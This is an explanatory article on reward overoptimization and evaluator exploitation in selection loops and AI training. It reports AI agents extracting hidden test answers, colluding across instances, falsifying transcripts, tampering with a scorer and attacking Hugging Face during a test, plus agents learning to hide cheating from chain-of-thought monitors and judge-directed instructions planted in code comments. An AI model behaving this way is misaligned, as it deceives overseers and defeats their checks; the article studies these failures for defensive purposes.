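Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge to find out how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They trained smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each judge, they recorded the gold score at the number of answers where that score was highest.

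The gain at this peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 1,000 comparisons allow a certain gain, this rule implies that doubling it takes about a trillion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern, because the plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest judge.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests a safe limit on how many answers to choose from. The limit grows with the number of comparisons relevant to the question, or possibly only with the square root of that number. Anyone who keeps adding candidates without improving the judge will eventually exceed it. The theory assumes normally distributed true values, and the researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

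### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when a score has no distinct flaw, its errors can make strong selection pointless if very large errors are common enough. Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an error more than five standard deviations above average occurs only about once in 3.5 million cases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, the probability of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so enormous values are rare but still occur.

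Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting on a score can end up achieving nothing. Suppose the score's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. If someone accepts only candidates above a threshold score and keeps raising the threshold, the average true value of the accepted candidates goes back to that of all candidates.

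A very high score can come from a high true value, a large error, or both. If true value and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly extreme values are more probable than one very extreme value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error, and the candidate's true value is probably ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that selection can raise true value to any level when the errors are light-tailed and independent and true value has no upper limit.

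They also examined a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the original. Heavy-tailed errors in the score can make this penalty ineffective. If a worthless answer scores a million, a model that gives it once in 10,000 times raises its average score by 100, but the penalty stays small because the model's behaviour has barely changed.

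Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two real reward models gave to random text and to text from a chatbot. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true value.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when true value has a maximum. If errors in the score are normally distributed, the top-scoring candidate's true value approaches this maximum as the number of candidates grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off above the average. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average.

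But even normally distributed errors can be harmful if they are larger for bad candidates. Suppose half the answers to a question are right. Right answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is twice as likely to be right as wrong, but one that scores 4 is about six times as likely to be wrong as right. The judge's scores are right on average, but picking the highest one still favours wrong answers once there are enough candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by treating selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones.

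This sometimes happens with real judges. Gui and colleagues used public data on 13 reward models and five sets of questions, with 32 answers to each question and a known correct result. In six of the 65 combinations of model and question set, the top eighth of answers by score were right less often than the average answer. All six involved the same set of programming problems.

In one of these combinations, choosing the better of two answers helped, but choosing the best of 32 left the share of correct answers 5.9 percentage points below its peak. In three others, selection lowered the share from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three judges, Nemotron-340B, was a very large model, so the advantage of size that Gao and colleagues found does not always hold. Another was Starling-7B, and a Starling model of that size was one of the two whose scores had looked light-tailed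 to Kwa and colleagues.

Harmful selection was therefore uncommon in this data, but with only 32 answers per question, a flaw as rare as one in 1,000 would appear in only about 3% of sets. Gui and colleagues stress that no test can show that selection is safe beyond the number of candidates it included. In one of their simulations, the errors were slightly heavy-tailed, so the true value must eventually fall with more candidates, but it was still rising at 512. These experiments also tested selection without inheritance, and copying selected candidates could make a rare error matter much sooner.

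### When more selection stays safe

If the score is exact, there is no error to select for. In the formula above, σ becomes 0 and the winner's expected true value is *z*(*n*). FunSearch's cap-set checker is exact, so searching through a million more candidates cannot make the result worse, although it may waste money. The guarantee covers only what the checker measures, so someone who wanted a set that is easy to understand could still be disappointed.

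Selection on a score stays helpful if the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Independence is hard to establish because it must hold among the very highest scores, where there are few examples. An evaluator's average accuracy is little direct evidence of it. Yet a loop that chooses the best of 64 candidates picks one from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time.

Early stopping works even when the errors are bad, as long as people stop before the decline. In the illustration with the rare flaw, that means stopping at around 70 candidates. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

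It is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising. Gui and colleagues used half of their data, including the correct results, to identify the risky combinations and choose a limit on the number of answers for each. They then tested the limits on the other half. Compared with always taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the limits raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point across all 65. A softer form of selection, which also gives lower-ranked answers a chance of being chosen, did about as well.

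*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that needs only the scores. This would take much less work, but it assumes that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Gui and colleagues tried using the spread of the highest scores, a simpler measure that doesn't require correct results, and it predicted the harmful cases no better than guessing. People probably need independent evidence of true value to know where the peak is. In a loop with inheritance, they also need it quickly, since in the arithmetic above a flaw takes only two generations to spread from 1% of candidates to all of them.

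A fresh test provides such evidence. If the error is pure noise, the top candidate's lucky error does not carry over to a second measurement. In the example with σ = 1, the best of 10,000 candidates has an expected score of 5.45 on the test used to select it, but only 2.72 on a new one, which is its expected true value. Google's engineers used this principle when they kept half of their matrix shapes out of AlphaEvolve's search for a faster kernel.

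The new test must not share the old test's flaws. When Oved and colleagues reran the winning scheduling programs and counted the transactions they handled, one evolutionary system's lead over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times as good to 1.02 times. On their data-transfer task, however, rerunning a program could reproduce the same false score, because the simulator calculated costs from figures the program itself supplied. The researchers had to compare those figures with the real network. Repeated use can also spoil a good test, because choosing among many winners by their results on it makes it another score under selection.

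A fresh test of a reward model consists of new human judgements of the answers it now favours. Developers can also use these judgements to retrain the model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by β*d* ln *k*. Going from one round to ten therefore raises the score as much as going from ten to 100. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the error that is ordinary noise.

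## How do candidates exploit gaps in the evaluator, and what stops them?

The rare flaw in the table above is imaginary, but researchers who run selection loops often find real ones. When a candidate scores high through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by doing the task, they call it evaluator exploitation or reward hacking. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories of unexpected results from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise in this field is probably the gap between what people meant to select for and what they selected for.

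### Exploitation without intent

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Each creature consisted of connected blocks and a simple neural network that moved its joints, and its score was its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed, and some somersaulted to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

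Closing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krcah later evolved virtual creatures to jump, and scored them on the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that started lowest, and got a long pole with a heavy top that fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving candidate programs and scoring them by how many tests they pass. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program passed.

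Other researchers scored GenProg's candidates by comparing their output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, so the other candidates also got perfect scores without doing anything.

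None of these creatures or programs was trying to fool anyone. Random changes produced a few that scored well for the wrong reason, and selection kept them. So a well-behaved language model is not enough to prevent exploitation. It can write a program with an unintentional mistake, and if the mistake raises the score, the loop will keep the program. Lehman and colleagues do report that researchers on the GenProg projects eventually closed the loopholes and got properly repaired programs.

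### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and an evolutionary loop to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The claim was surprising because engineers had already spent years making many of those operations fast.

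The evaluator was supposed to reject any kernel whose results differed from PyTorch's. But some kernels seemed to read PyTorch's correct answer from memory the evaluator had just used. Such a kernel can skip most of the calculation, so it finishes quickly and still appears correct.

Programmers outside Sakana discovered the problem almost immediately by running the kernels themselves. One reported that a supposedly much faster kernel was about three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, said Sakana should have been suspicious because its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results. Sakana credited the X user main_horse with identifying the flaw. It acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat, apologised, tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

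Rerunning a few of the top kernels in a fresh program would have revealed the error before the announcement. The size of the claimed speed-ups was also evidence against them. When experts have already optimized something heavily, a hundredfold improvement is more likely to come from a flaw in the evaluator than from a better program.

### What capable agents add

The programs that GenProg evolved found loopholes by chance. An AI agent that can read files and run commands can look for them, including by examining the evaluator if it has access.

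In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

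The measurement depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

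Cheating can ruin a measurement even when the testers catch it. METR notes that how much a model cheats can depend on the test's instructions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an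 AI safety organisation.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and many began looking for a way to cheat. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they worked out in less than four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task.

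The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a model to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but because the agents expected one, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, including by trying to tamper with their own transcripts and the scorer.

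The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt reports that this was also the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when the period under investigation ended.

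The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not run the main model involved, an internal OpenAI model that had not been released. ExploitGym was a test rather than a selection loop, and the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training. Their investigation provides no direct evidence that training with automated scorers taught the agents being investigated to focus so much on the scorer, though that is a natural suspicion.

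These agents expected someone to check their transcripts and responded by shaping what the transcripts showed, which suggests that the prospect of inspection may not stop a capable agent from cheating.

### Putting the scorer out of reach

The simplest defence is to separate the candidate from the evaluator. The candidate runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it can send back only its output. A program on a different machine holds the correct answers and calculates the score. This separation would have prevented GenProg's candidate from deleting the target files and Sakana's kernels from picking up answers from the evaluator's memory.

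Restricting a candidate's access is easy if the candidate is a short program for packing boxes, which needs no files or internet connection. It is much harder if the candidate is an agent that has to install software and run code. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused work in its research systems that could execute code or reach the internet, and restored it gradually under tighter restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the higher standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

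In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further and recommended training the most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI now runs them inside several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It acknowledges its new requirements slow releases. It also says the incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

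Isolating the evaluator protects it from interference but cannot correct a bad scoring rule. Sims's creatures, for example, got high scores by falling over, without interfering with the evaluator.

### Hidden test cases

A candidate program that has access to the tests may contain the answers instead of a method for finding them. Tests hidden from both the candidates and the language model will expose this, because a program that stores the answers to the visible tests will fail on the hidden ones.

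Hidden cases, like any new test, do not help if they share the old test's flaw, and GenProg's empty list would have passed them too. Lehman and colleagues describe a subtler example, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. Many of the best networks ignored the objects, because the experiment always presented food and poison in turn and a network could do well by alternating between eating and not eating. More cases from the same procedure would have had the same pattern. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

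The cases must also stay hidden, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a capable agent may gain access to them. Even if it can't, it learns a little about them from each score. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 true-or-false questions and returns only the number of correct answers. A candidate can start with any set of answers and change one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and reversing those that lower it. After about 1,000 attempts it has every answer right without having read any of the questions. A selection loop does much the same thing without a plan, since it keeps whatever scores better.

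People can reveal less about the hidden cases by testing only a few finalists on them or by reporting only whether a candidate passed, but the search then has less information to guide it. Good hidden cases also take time to write, and they may contain mistakes, as some widely used coding benchmarks do.

### A second agent that inspects the winners

Both the empty list and the deleted files would have been obvious to anyone who looked. People cannot read thousands of candidates, but another AI agent can. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built this kind of inspection into an evolutionary system called Vesper. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A candidate that fails cannot become a parent, which is meant to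 stop one exploit from taking over the population.

The researchers tested Vesper on a single problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, the sum of their radii cannot exceed about 2.88. The best known arrangements reach about 2.636. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the candidates and nobody inspected them, the top scores exceeded ten billion.

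When the second agent inspected candidates, it rejected 7.8% of those from GPT-5.2-Codex in one version of the system and 16.6% in another, which let the model look up all earlier attempts. It rejected none from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often.

A test of two models on one problem is weak evidence for such a general claim. The inspector that found nothing wrong with the smaller model's programs was the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. But the smaller model also produced no impossible scores in the runs without inspection, which suggests that it did cheat less.

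Inspection used part of a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. This left about a quarter fewer candidates with GPT-5.2-Codex, for example 338 instead of 452. The researchers write that inspection improved the results with this model, but their published figures don't show an improvement. The best valid score was 2.63599 with or without inspection in one version of Vesper, and slightly lower with inspection in the other. With the smaller model, whose candidates had no exploits to remove, inspection made the results worse.

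Each result comes from only two runs. In the runs without inspection, the researchers excluded only scores above 3, so a subtle exploit with a believable score could have counted as valid. The inspector clearly helped remove absurd winners, but a rule rejecting any score above 2.88 would have removed them with almost no effort. Inspection is more valuable on problems where nobody knows the limit in advance.

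Inspection also requires an accurate record of what the candidate did. Agents falsified some of the recorded results in at least 96 of the transcripts from the ExploitGym test, or about 7%. Wijk and colleagues say the falsifications they noticed were small and obvious tests, but they may have missed more sophisticated ones. Guidelines that OpenAI published on September 29, 2026 recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

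### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the cases someone has chosen. Someone states a property in mathematical language, and a program checks each step of a proof that the candidate has it. A candidate that behaves well on every test but lacks the property on some other input cannot pass this check.

CryptOpt, a research system for speeding up encryption code, combines evolutionary search with proof. It generates variants of a program by making small changes, such as reordering instructions, then times them on a real processor and keeps the fastest. A separate checker verifies that the winner computes the same mathematical function as the original, and CryptOpt's developers have proved the checker correct. The timings may still contain errors, but the checker rejects any fast program that gives wrong answers.

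A proof guarantees only the properties stated in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order. GenProg's program outputs an empty list, which is always in order, so a proof checker would approve it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. A program that meets both requirements has to sort, but it could take a thousand years, because neither requirement limits its running time.

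Writing the properties and building tools to prove them takes specialist work. Proof suits encryption, where mistakes are serious and mathematicians have already defined the correct answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful reply or a well-designed web page, so a proof cannot replace the evaluator for those tasks, but it can still guarantee narrower properties, such as that a program never writes to certain files.

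### Why a detector should stay out of the score

Lowering the score of every candidate that a cheating detector catches removes those candidates, but the cheats it misses still reproduce.

In the earlier example of inheritance, a flaw spread from 100 candidates to all 10,000 in two generations. Suppose the flaw is a way of cheating, and a detector catches 90 of those 100 cheats. If the descendants of the other ten all inherit whatever hid their ancestors from the detector, it catches none of them and reports no cheating. The cheats grow from ten to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, so the detector delays the flaw's spread to the whole population by one generation.

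The result depends on why the detector misses cheats. If it missed them purely by chance and caught 90% in every generation, ten of the 100 cheats would survive and leave 100 offspring, so cheating would stay at 1%.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which computer programs could inherit the ability to evade a test. Charles Ofria was studying mutations in self-copying programs and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying themselves while it lasted.

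Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, so some passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This rule is also part of the selection process, but it measures copying speed in the main environment itself, so a program can't evade it by copying slowly in a separate test.

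Developers rarely have such a direct measure of whether an AI model is cheating. Some of the best evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that a language model was much better at detecting reward hacking when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The researchers also tried penalising the agent when its reasoning revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the agent learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

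OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend penalising models that try to exploit a test environment, but they also recommend that the automated graders used in reinforcement learning should not see the model's reasoning. This combination makes sense because the penalty may teach a model either to stop cheating or to cheat less visibly, and reasoning that has never affected the score can help people find out which has happened.

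The September guidelines are recommendations, and OpenAI has not always met this standard. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the models' reasoning during some training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

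Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the company accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two earlier models. The error went unnoticed for a long time. Two leading developers have now failed to reliably keep a detector out of the score.

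When a detector outside the score raises an alarm, people still have to respond. They can stop the run, find the loophole, repair the evaluator and restart from candidates that predate the exploit. If they keep adjusting and restarting until the alarm stops, they are also selecting for runs that don't trigger the detector, which may include runs with exploits it misses. This selection pressure is much weaker than if the detector were part of the score, because it acts on a handful of runs rather than on every candidate.

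METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR also praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. It says it could become more worried if future models show far less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI calls this an open research priority.

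## What happens when a language model or an audience does the scoring?

A test can confirm that a sorting program works, but nobody can write a comparable test for a good short story, poster or advertisement. Human judges tire quickly, so developers now use two cheaper substitutes. One is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade candidates or choose between them. The other is an audience metric, such as the share of viewers who click on an advertisement.

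### Breeding stories with a language model as critic

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, using a language model to both write and judge opinion pieces, poems, and short stories about a spy and a politician. They kept the stories in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid that holds the best candidate of each type. One version of the grid sorted stories by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic.

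In each round, the system put a few existing texts into a prompt and had the model write a similar one. It then asked a language model to answer yes or no to whether the new text was a good story on the requested topic, and used the probability of the answer as the score. The answers to similar questions about genre and ending determined the story's place in the grid.

After 2,000 rounds, the texts in the grid scored higher and were more varied than those from four simpler methods. One of those methods selected only for quality, and one of its stories had no spy in it. But a language model had produced these scores, as well as the ones that guided the search, so readers might not have agreed with them. Bradley and colleagues had people rate a sample of the texts and report that these ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the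 experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but later projects have not always checked their scores against human ratings.

### Splitting a vague request into yes-or-no questions

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, a system meant to avoid questions like "Is this a good chart?", which are hard to answer consistently. One AI agent splits the user's request into separate requirements, such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A second agent produces four candidates. A third, the judge, marks each requirement as met or not met and comments on what to fix.

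A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets, so a chart that meets seven of ten gets 0.7. The top-scoring half become parents, and the second agent revises them using the judge's comments. The best candidates also pass unchanged into the next generation. The experiments ran for three generations, with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano as the main writer and its larger GPT-4o as the judge.

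On a set of software development tasks, MADE's programs met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing systems. The best of MADE's first four attempts met 48.5%, so evolution added about 13 percentage points. But MADE completely solved only 1.8% of the tasks after evolution, down from 3.6% before, while GPT-Pilot solved 5.5%. These percentages fit one, two and three tasks out of 55, so the differences could easily be chance. Still, meeting most of the requirements may not be enough for a customer who wants a working application.

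The other three tests compared MADE with a single attempt by a small OpenAI model. On instructions with many constraints, the share of answers that satisfied all of them rose from 72% to 95%. The average score on questions testing reasoning, planning and similar abilities rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and on charts it rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. MADE spent about five times as much as the single attempt on the hardest instructions and 17 times as much on the charts. Sampling several answers and keeping the best might therefore achieve some of the gain.

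Zhao and colleagues report no human check of these results. For the charts and the reasoning questions, the final scores also came from the judge agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement people would notice. They did test the judge's consistency, by adding noise to the chart images and by making the judge's output more random. Repeated ratings of the same chart agreed closely, at 0.93 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But a consistent judge can still make the same error every time, and candidates can exploit that error.

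Splitting the request into a list of requirements helps oversight because a person can read the list and notice what is missing. For example, a list that covers only a chart's type, title and labels would miss a vertical axis that starts at 95 and exaggerates a company's growth. GenProg's empty-list output exposed the same kind of gap in the tests for a sorting program. In MADE, a language model also writes the requirements, so no person has reviewed the criterion unless someone reads the list.

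### What LLM judges get wrong

Some LLM judges give higher marks to whichever answer they read first. InfoQ's *Agentic Fitness Functions*, an article on using AI agents to review software changes, recommends running important comparisons in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. In a selection loop, this bias does little lasting harm if the program shuffles the order, because candidates don't pass on their position in the prompt to their offspring. But if the loop always shows the current best candidate first, that candidate may beat better ones.

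A preference for long answers is more dangerous because candidates can inherit length. If the judge gives longer essays slightly better marks, each generation may be longer than the one before. But on the hardest instructions in MADE's tests, the evolved answers averaged 1,987 characters and the single attempts 2,025, so length cannot explain the evolved answers' higher scores. Requirements such as "mentions the delivery date" probably help prevent this growth, because padding doesn't satisfy them.

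A candidate can also score higher by including text that doesn't improve it. InfoQ warns that code comments can contain instructions for the judge to ignore a criterion. A language model may also add a line such as "this version meets all requirements" without anyone intending to mislead the judge, and if the line raises the score, selection will keep it. Developers can instruct the judge to treat everything in a candidate as evidence and never as instructions, but they also need to test whether the judge does so.

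Some language-model judges favour writing in their own style. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite research in which language models recognised and favoured their own output, and they suspect that a similar bias may have affected their experiments.

They also measured how often one judge, GPT-4o, was wrong. It checked sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for five kinds of problem, and its answers matched human labels on 88 of 100 examples. Agreement was worst on whether a post encouraged unsafe behaviour, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases that people had identified. Newer models may do better, but accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to accuracy on the outputs that a long search selects.

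### When judge and writer share blind spots

Developers often use models from the same company for both writing and judging, as Zhao and colleagues did. These models have probably learned from much of the same text, and the company may have trained them in similar ways. If the writing model learned a false date from a popular website, the judging model may have learned it too.

Suppose 10% of a writer's answers contain a factual error, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If the judge misses one error in ten, about 1% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If it misses eight in ten because it makes the same factual mistakes as the writer, about 8% will be wrong. The judge's scores would not show which case applied. In a selection loop, the missed errors can also spread, as undetected cheats can.

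Shared blind spots are also a reason to discount GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's approval of its own programs in the Vesper experiment. InfoQ recommends a separate judge model where possible. A model from another company should have somewhat different blind spots, though much of its training text probably comes from the same public websites. For factual claims, giving the judge a trustworthy document to check against is better than relying on what either model learned in training.

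### Calibration against past human decisions

The main reply to these worries is to test the judge before trusting it. InfoQ suggests collecting 20 to 50 past cases that experts have classified as acceptable, risky or unacceptable. Developers run the judge on these cases and adjust its instructions until they understand how often it errs in each direction and how much its answers vary. They repeat the test whenever they change the model or the instructions. At first the judge only gives advice, and uncertain or high-stakes cases go to a person.

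Calibration lets a few dozen careful human decisions influence thousands of automated ones. It also lets people look at specific cases where the judge's score differed from the experts' and argue about which was right.

However, 50 cases are too few to detect rare errors reliably. A judge that gets all 50 right could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 cases, the limit is about 14%. Developers who keep rewriting the instructions until the judge matches all 50 expert decisions risk fitting the instructions to those cases, so they should set some other cases aside for testing.

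A larger set would help with all of this, but past decisions can only cover what people have already seen, and a selection loop exists to produce new things. An experienced editor's old decisions may cover ordinary weak openings and dull endings well, but not a style that evolved last week because the judge scores it highly. Rerunning the old cases will reveal a change in the judge but not in the candidates. As with reward models, people have to judge some of the current winners to detect changes in the candidates, preferably without seeing their scores.

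### Training on real clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's language model on the behaviour of Facebook users.

The researchers started with ads for which the advertiser had written several texts and kept everything else the same, including the picture and the target audience. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, counted as better. The researchers used about 7 million such pairs to train a reward model to predict which text would do better, then used reinforcement learning to train a version of Meta's Llama 2 to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

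This reward model was right on only about 57% of new pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Noise in the click data may explain part of the low accuracy. A text needed only 2,000 views to qualify. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the better one will be ahead after 2,000 views each only about 64% of the time.

When training went on too long, the reward model's scores kept rising but the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with their stand-in judge. Jiang and colleagues also had to penalise length, because the model tended to write overly long texts. To choose which version of the model to keep, they watched the scores from a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a few texts.

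For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or one trained to imitate a curated set of ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 13%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from the larger number of variations.

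The experiment measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, none of which would show whether the new texts were less accurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that even clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

Advertisers can still stop a false claim, because they must select each text before anyone else sees it. They know their products, and some have reason to worry about complaints. The researchers suggest that a future reward model could consider how likely advertisers are to select a text. This would probably save advertisers time, but it would also train the language model to write texts that get past advertisers, the only people who check them.

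### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

El and Zou looked for side effects that Meta's experiment did not measure. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, speeches for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the information provided.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages and an audience of 20 chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20 members, using a short biography for each, such as one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the messages on those that won a majority. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

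Afterwards, the trained models competed against their original versions on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Unsupported numbers" are any figures that did not appear in the source material. El and Zou call these disinformation.

| Task and problem | Model | Wins against original version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
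|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
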